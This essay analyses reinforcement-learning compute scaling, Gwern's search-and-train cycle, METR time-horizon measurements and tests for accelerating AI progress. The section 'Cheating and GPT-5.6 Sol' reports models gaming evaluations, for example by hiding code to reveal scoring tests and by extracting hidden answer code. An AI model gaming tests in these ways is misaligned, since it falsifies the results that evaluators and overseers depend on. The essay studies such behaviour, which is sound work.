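At the launch of o3 in April 2025, OpenAI showed a chart in which o3 had about ten times as much training compute as o1, but the presenters didn't say what kind of compute it was. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) concluded that it was almost certainly compute for reinforcement learning. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scored about 25% on AIME, which a model with so little total training could hardly have done.

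Outsiders can also use the chart to check Ord's slope over a longer range. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points for each, close to the 16.5 points in the o1 chart. On another of OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third as many tokens, so ten times the RL helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed one.

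RL compute could grow tenfold in four months, faster than any company can expand its data centres, because it started as a tiny part of total compute. The table shows how the total changes if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a share Ord uses as an illustration.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
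| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5 times |

Each row has ten times as much RL as the one above and, if the straight line continues, brings the same improvement. The first such improvement requires 9% more compute than the row above, and the third requires more than five times as much.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row o1 or o3 belongs in. Epoch AI's best clue was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with benchmark scores much like o1's. Its RL cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining the model it started from. The share was less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But those two were first trained on worked solutions, many written by other reasoning models, so a laboratory with no better model to copy would probably have to spend a larger share.

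Epoch AI predicted that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, around fourfold a year. Epoch AI also warned that laboratories might run short of suitable problems, or spend far more on trial experiments than on the final run.

By November 2025 Ord thought that AI companies could not scale up RL cheaply for much longer. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and he guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before further RL became too expensive.

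Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objected that Ord's slopes come from a few points on one company's charts, and that they describe RL as OpenAI practised it in 2024 and early 2025. RL was then so cheap that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In one study of RL at much smaller scales, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope.

The cost of reaching a fixed score also falls quickly. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only to around a third. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls five- to tenfold per year. I think the objection about slopes is a good reason to distrust Ord's exact figure of 10,000, but it doesn't change the arithmetic in the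 table.

### Curves with a ceiling

Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a straight line on these charts has to be the middle of a longer curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the whole curve with an S-shaped function:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With an R₀ of 20%, an A of 80%, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, a model reaches 25% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 10,000, 75% after 100,000 and 79% after a million. In the middle of that run, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 25 percentage points, so someone who saw only that part would expect about 100% after a million GPU-hours.

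A better method can lower C_mid, so that the model reaches the same ceiling with less compute, or it can raise the ceiling. Raising the ceiling matters more, because the old method could not have reached the higher level with any amount of compute.

These fits predict performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and they leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is erratic. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether S-curves and straight lines fitted early in training could predict later results. The accuracy of these predictions depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

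### What OpenAI has disclosed since o3

OpenAI has published very little about compute since the o3 chart, apart from the figure of more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Brockman called Astra OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next.

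Compute depends not only on the number of GPUs but also on the type of chip, how long the run lasted and how busy the chips were. xAI had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs more than a year earlier. On its launch page, OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't say how much compute went to each. So outsiders can't place Astra in the table above, or tell whether its abilities come more from RL or from a larger pretrained model.

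### Gwern's argument

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed that search and training could feed each other. He made the argument in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, and Simon Willison (2025) was quoting it by 16 January. Gwern thought people had misunderstood what o1 was for. Its main use, he wrote, was to generate training data for the next model, in a cycle with four steps:

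1. o1 searches. It works on a hard problem at great length, often over many attempts, until one of them reaches the right answer.
2. OpenAI cleans up the successful attempt by cutting the dead ends, which leaves a short, direct solution.
3. The next model trains on these solutions and learns to produce in one go what its predecessor found only by searching.
4. The new model searches in its turn. It starts from a better base, so it can reach problems that were out of range before.

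A made-up example shows why this could work. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. OpenAI runs 5,000 attempts, keeps the five or so that succeed, does the same for thousands of similar problems and trains a new model on the results. The new model solves such problems once in ten attempts. If training also raises the success rate on harder problems from one in a million to one in 1,000, OpenAI can collect solutions to those too and repeat the cycle.

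Gwern pointed out that even a short search can make a model perform like one that is hundreds or thousands of times larger. Training on the results of a search is therefore a little like training on data from a future model. He expected nearly all the compute to go to searching, because the final training needs little by comparison. He also wondered why a laboratory would sell its best model when it could use the same chips to make a better one. But OpenAI has kept releasing models every month or two, and outsiders can't know what it holds back.

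OpenAI has confirmed part of step 3. Bubeck has described how one model's output was used to train the next, with o3 writing a curriculum for GPT-5, although a curriculum isn't the same as a set of cleaned-up solutions.

Step 2 may be harder than it sounds. One reply to Gwern said that a model learns poorly from another model's reasoning if someone has reordered it or kept only the successful part. Gwern later advised against being too strict about the reasoning at first. If only one attempt in 1,000 reaches the right answer, he argued, a laboratory that also requires elegant reasoning may have nothing to train on. He suggested accepting any reasoning that reaches the right answer, however rambling, and training for shorter and stricter solutions once the model is stronger.

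Gwern's comment is best known for a sentence about recursive self-improvement in which "o4 or o5" automates AI research and does the rest of the work. He was describing what people at OpenAI might believe, trying to work out why several of them sounded almost euphoric. (Another commenter doubted that the most excitable accounts belonged to OpenAI employees.) After some of the reactions, Gwern added that he didn't think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to, and that the o1 method might be "one weird trick" that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to normal. Further down, he wrote that it didn't look like a breakout to him, that he expected it to plateau, and that he couldn't see what justified OpenAI's confidence.

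### Evidence from a board game

Gwern's main evidence came from experiments in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that already contains Gwern's cycle. The network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network then trains on games played using that search. The improved network makes the next search better.

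Jones found that playing strength rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute until the networks played perfectly. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. He then took networks from fixed points in their training and varied how much they searched before each move. More search helped a lot at first, but then the gains leveled off.

Gwern called search "a stimulant drug that juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". Beyond a certain point, only a better network makes search more productive, and the search has already produced the data to train one. Jones also found that, on a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training reduced the search needed for the same performance by a factor of about 15.

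The results probably aren't specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

In Hex, ten times as much training could replace 15 times as much search, but between OpenAI's o1 and o3, ten times as much RL could replace only about three times as many tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because Jones also varied the size of his networks, while OpenAI's chart seems to show only additional RL. A cycle that trains a larger model each time might therefore do better than the chart suggests.

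Ord's most pessimistic estimate also depends on how much test-time compute it takes to match an increase in training. He calculated that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match one full GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining. He assumed that 100 times as much training equals roughly 1,000 times as much test-time compute, and cited Jones as one of two sources. But Jones's figure is 15 times as much test-time compute for each tenfold increase in training, or 225 times for a hundredfold increase. Ord's rule is that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, so the requirement becomes about 50,000 times as much RL (225 squared). This would still be far too expensive for a laboratory that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining, but it is a twentieth of Ord's estimate.

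Perfect play in Hex also took about seven times as much compute with each extra row and column, so a 9 × 9 board needed over 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Even when a cycle of search and training works perfectly, it may need rapidly growing compute just to keep up with harder problems.

### Where the reward comes from

The best objection to Gwern's argument came from a commenter who kept asking how the model's answers are checked. In Hex, a player wins by connecting their two sides of the board, so the winner is easy to determine from the rules, and the algorithm can generate unlimited new games. In mathematics, somebody has to supply both the problem and the answer. The commenter suspected that people had written most of o1's problems and answers, in which case progress would stop at about the level of the hardest problems that people could write and solve.

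A second model could do the checking, but the first can't reliably improve beyond what the checker can judge correctly. It may also learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Gwern conceded much of this. He wrote that AlphaZero can't get around the rules of Go, and that even a perfect proof checker can't distinguish a valuable theorem from an ugly tautology.

Others replied more hopefully that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language without a known proof to compare it with. It can also test a program by running it, or compare a simulation with the real system.

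Later results count against the claim that models would stop at the hardest problems people could solve. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes two new results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce that to 186. It also improved part of a bound on large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Whatever problems Astra trained on, it could apply what it learned to problems with no known answer.

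Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because people or computers can check a proof. In 2026, Brockman asked of open-ended work such as writing, "How do you decide if something was thumbs up or thumbs down?", in a conversation quoted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*. OpenAI is trying to extend RL beyond tasks that are easy to verify, which Pachocki discusses in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

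### Whether the gains carry over

If RL on checkable tasks also improved judgement, the lack of a reward for judgement would matter much less. Gwern doubted that it did, writing that being superb at programming doesn't make a model a genius at booking plane tickets. But he also noted that o3 had improved at more than maths, and that models trained on varied enough data sometimes begin to generalise quite suddenly.

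In an early comparison, OpenAI showed human trainers anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The trainers strongly preferred o1-preview's answers for data analysis, programming and maths, but not for some tasks that mainly involved writing.

Cheng and colleagues ran a more controlled test on two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained both on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but this was a poor guide to their results in other subjects, since on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task.

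They also found a possible problem for Gwern's cycle. After RL, the models usually solved more maths problems than before on the first attempt, but fewer when given 1,024 attempts. RL seems to have made them rely more on the strategies they already used most. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used in a set of attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Step 4 of the cycle depends on rare successes, which may become rarer if a model tries fewer approaches.

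This didn't happen on every task. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen had rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. About one answer in eight used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though the original model might have produced it with more attempts. These models are far smaller than OpenAI's, and the training lasted only 200 steps, so the results are better evidence that such problems can occur than that they occurred at OpenAI.

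OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra contain a hint of the same unevenness:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on recently discovered software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Database migration (internal) | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Data science (internal) | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Medicinal chemistry (internal) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Design (internal) | 47.4% | 50.0% |

An attack either works or it doesn't, while good design is largely a matter of judgement. But Astra also gained very little on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, which doesn't fit this pattern. OpenAI doesn't explain how it scored the design tasks. None of these tests measures the judgement that matters most for self-improvement, such as choosing which experiment to run.

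### A boost that happens once?

The amounts of compute used for RL suggest a simple explanation for the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 that doesn't require AI to have improved itself. On this explanation, laboratories found a method that worked well at very low cost and scaled it up by several orders of magnitude, and progress would slow once the method made up a large part of the total cost.

*METR Time Horizons* (February 2026) made this case with data from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests leading AI models. Time horizons had been growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The analysis predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, as RL took up a sizeable fraction of compute, and a full return in 2027 to the old doubling time of seven months. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.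 The analysis also allowed that growth could accelerate instead, if models become useful enough to speed up research.

Some readers thought the slowdown had already begun. One pointed out that the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. The author replied that the usual 50% horizon had no such clear break, and wanted to wait for more models.

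The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's index doesn't show one among OpenAI's models either. Those models gained 7.3 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5 and 7.8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores are uncertain by several points.

That is evidence against the one-time-boost hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it. The prediction depended on RL reaching a large share of training compute, and OpenAI hasn't published that share. If RL is still a small part of the total, the period when it was easy to scale up has lasted longer than expected. If it is already a large part, something else has kept progress going, possibly more efficient RL, larger pretrained models or AI models that help with the research.

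## Testing whether the pace has changed

Time horizons can double every few months without their growth rate increasing. If a horizon rises from one hour to two in seven months and from two hours to four in the next seven, the second gain is twice as large in hours, but the growth rate is the same. On a logarithmic axis, steady doubling appears as a straight line, which would bend upward if the growth rate increased.

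The pace can change once or keep changing. The table shows three made-up histories, each starting with a time horizon of one hour.

| Month | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 7 months, then every 3.5 from month 14 | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 21 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 28 | 16 | 64 | 148 |

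One new training method could cause a single bend. Gains that compound should make the doublings keep getting shorter. At month 21 these two histories are almost identical, and only at month 28 are they far apart, so it takes a good deal of data after a bend to tell whether the line has straightened out again. (Doublings that kept shrinking at this rate would also take the horizon to infinity at month 35, so no real series could follow that curve for long.)

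### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known data on the pace of progress come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a program that scores the result. The measurement takes four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4.
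2. The model attempts each task six times, working as an agent. Reviewers then check the attempts for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

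ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task, here in minutes. For a given β, a more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power of α/β.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's first results for GPT-5 were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points determine the curve relating success rate to task length, with α about 4.01 and β about 0.565. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed in 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 66% at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks. The success rate declines gradually, with no sudden drop at 2 hours 17 minutes.

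METR (2026) explains that the time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the length of time a model can work on its own, but the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The human times are for newcomers to a project, so an engineer who works on the same code every day might need far less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

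GPT-5's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, while METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Extra attempts at the same task therefore add little information, and estimating the horizon more precisely requires more tasks.

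### OpenAI's models on two task suites

METR's original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced it with a suite of 228, which it described in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Task suite | Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) |
| 1 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) |
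| 1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min (1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min) |
| 1.1 | o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| 1.1 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 11 h 18 min (5 h to 40 h), not robust |

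Results from the two suites shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks, which is more than its 49% lead over o3 on the original suite. A chart that used suite 1 for o3 and suite 1.1 for GPT-5 would show a gain of 133%, but neither suite alone shows a gain above 77%.

On suite 1.1, the time horizon of OpenAI's models more than tripled in the eight months from o3 to GPT-5.2, then stopped growing for two releases. The apparent decline with GPT-5.4 may not be real. Its 5.7-hour figure comes from *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an AI-generated news report. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026, after publishing its first figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex but before adding GPT-5.4.

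### Working out a doubling time

Anyone can calculate a doubling time from two models:

doubling time = days between the releases ÷ log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, and on the original suite the horizon rose from 92 minutes to 137, a factor of 1.49. The base-2 logarithm of 1.49 is 0.575, so that is a little over half a doubling. At that rate, a full doubling would take 113 ÷ 0.575 = 197 days, or about 6.5 months.

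That is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR had found for 2019 to 2025, but two data points are weak evidence. The doubling time would be almost 12 months if o3's true horizon was 20% higher than METR's estimate, and 4.4 months if it was lower by the same factor. Both horizons are well inside METR's interval for o3, though some of the errors probably cancel out because both models took the same tasks. On suite 1.1, the same two models give a doubling time of 4.5 months.

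A doubling time calculated from only two models can be badly wrong. A personal blog, *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated one of 49 days from GPT-5.2, which had a horizon of 394 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 56 days later with a horizon of 870 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 390 minutes. Using that model as the second point would show no growth. The blog also fitted an accelerating curve to the best models and predicted a horizon of more than 60 hours by July 2026. METR's highest figure in November, on harder tasks, was 27 hours.

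Modest differences in doubling time have large effects over a year, because

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 10-fold in one year and 100-fold in two.

### Lines through many models

A trend line fitted to a dozen models is much more reliable than one fitted to two. METR fitted such lines to the models that had the longest time horizon when they came out, starting from three different dates.

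| Models included | Doubling time on suite 1 | Doubling time on suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (using suite 1 for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If horizons had followed one steady exponential, the doubling time would be about the same in all three rows. On both suites, it is much shorter when the early models are left out, so growth has sped up.

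The change in trend was hard to see while it was happening. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. He had thought that the rapid scaling of RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

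In METR's most recent estimate, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) used new and harder tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Models do worse on the judgement tasks that the update also covers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the result as about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

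A rise from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over about 20 months. This is another calculation from two points, and on different tasks, but the result roughly agrees with METR's fitted line.

The November figure shows no sign of a second bend. Its doubling time of 110 days is about the same as the 109 days METR had found for models since 2024 on suite 1, and longer than the 89 days on suite 1.1. Because the tasks differ, we can't tell whether growth slowed in 2026. But if AI had been shortening each doubling by a fifth, as in the made-up example, the latest doubling time should have been well below the earlier ones.

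### Epoch AI's test for a bend

METR's three rows depend on where each period starts, and someone who tries enough starting dates can usually find a bend. Epoch AI ran a more systematic test in April 2026. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on suite 1.1
- an index that combines several maths benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models have five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools

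The choice of models can affect the answer too. Companies now release models more often, and a chart with one point per release can mistake a busier schedule for faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

| Version of the data | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Records | Models that beat every earlier model when they came out |
| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
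| Daily best | The best score available on each day, which stays flat until a new record |
| Daily best, smoothed | The same, but with a straight line from each record to the next |

The smoothed version accounts for the release schedule most directly, because ten small records during a month produce nearly the same line as one large record at the end of it.

Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each version. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third used a line that could break, with the data determining whether and where. The other five bend upwards continuously, and the most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date.

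A flexible curve will almost always fit past data better than a straight line, even if its extra bends only follow noise. So Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, measured how far the curve missed the results of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also removed parts of the data to see whether a different curve would predict best.

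Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the conclusion was the same in all four versions of the data. On those three measures, using separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, which is what a new training method would produce. But several of the continuously bending curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the study can't rule out continued acceleration. It also can't isolate the cause, because companies began to use more RL, more test-time compute and long written reasoning within the same few months.

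WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent RL hasn't focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show neither a slowdown nor a second bend in the trend. They rose 14.2 points in the 11 months before GPT-5 and 11.1 in the 11 months after, a difference within the margin of error. The best evidence for a recent acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress had become roughly twice as fast. That estimate draws on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone allow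 a less dramatic interpretation.

Growth on benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to growth on real work. Faisal reports an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 to 41 times as long, and that ratio had roughly tripled since June. If METR's horizons double every 3.6 months, they grew about 2.6-fold in those five months, which would mean horizons on real work hardly grew. But people probably give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

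### Too few long tasks

METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Suite 1.1 has 31. That is still few for measuring models whose time horizons are longer than a working day, and METR had usable human completion times for only five of the 31.

The curve is easiest to fit when a model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others of about the same length. Once the model solves nearly every task in the suite, the 50% point depends on a few failures or lies beyond the longest task. On suite 1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. With the extra tasks in suite 1.1, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

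Suite 1.1 was already "nearly saturated" by the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A small suite is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that very few tasks covered the lengths that mattered most in 2025, and that METR had publicly described their topics. Most tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could write or buy training data on the same topics, perhaps only to sell a better coding agent, and its models' horizons would grow faster than their general ability.

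### Changing the tasks changes the trend

When METR moved to version 1.1 of its task suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower horizons for early models and higher ones for recent models made the trend line steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The old and new trend lines cover overlapping but not identical sets of models. METR attributes the changed horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random noise.

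METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this made little difference. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

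The flat stretch has little effect on the overall trend. Their statistical model also estimates each AI's general ability without converting it into minutes, and those estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published chart. The flat stretch is mainly a problem for anyone who takes a specific horizon, such as 12 minutes, literally.

It is still an open question whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond the present range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it will. If tasks of 20 hours and 200 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability would greatly increase time horizons, and METR's chart would bend upward even though the pace of research had stayed the same.

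### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

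The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

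Testing for acceleration with Sol gives very different answers depending on how METR scores the attempts. Measured from GPT-5.2's horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes about seven months earlier, the doubling time is roughly nine months under the standard rule, two months if METR discards the attempts, and six weeks or less if it counts them as successes.

METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model is dangerous, but a time horizon inferred from the trend can't be used to test whether the trend has changed.

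The problem seems to have worsened within a few months. Smith reports that GPT-5.4's horizon would rise from 5.7 hours to 13 if cheating counted as success, a factor of 2.3. For Sol the factor is at least 24, although its longer horizon also depends on fewer tasks. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If newer models cheat more, the standard rule will lower the most recent scores and could hide a real acceleration.

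### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used experts' estimates for 29% of the tasks in suite 1.1. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. Even when people did the tasks, each task typically had only about four attempts, and METR averages only the successful ones.

On 29 November 2026 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published a reanalysis that carries these uncertainties through to the final results. The horizons themselves turned out to be rather fragile:

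- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. Someone who gives up after five hours would presumably have needed longer than that to finish, so leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

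The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all task times by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, a rise from 2 hours to 4 was really a rise from 1 hour to 2, which is still one doubling. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line shifts up or down without changing its slope.

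An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data. Suppose those engineers took 16 hours on tasks that would take a typical engineer 24. If the measured horizon rose from one hour to 16, the true horizon would have risen from one hour to 24. That is 4.6 doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the measured one. If experts' estimates for the longest tasks are too high, the true doubling time would instead be longer.

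## Testing whether a model can do AI research

METR measures time horizons mostly on tasks whose results can be checked, so a model that can finish a 27-hour programming job might still be bad at deciding which jobs are worth doing. Testing whether models can improve their successors requires tasks drawn from AI research and a standard for how well a model must do. OpenAI published its own standard in April 2025.

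### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra precautions. It tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. The thresholds for self-improvement are:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
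|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024 | Meet a High standard of security |
| Critical (leading indicator) | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
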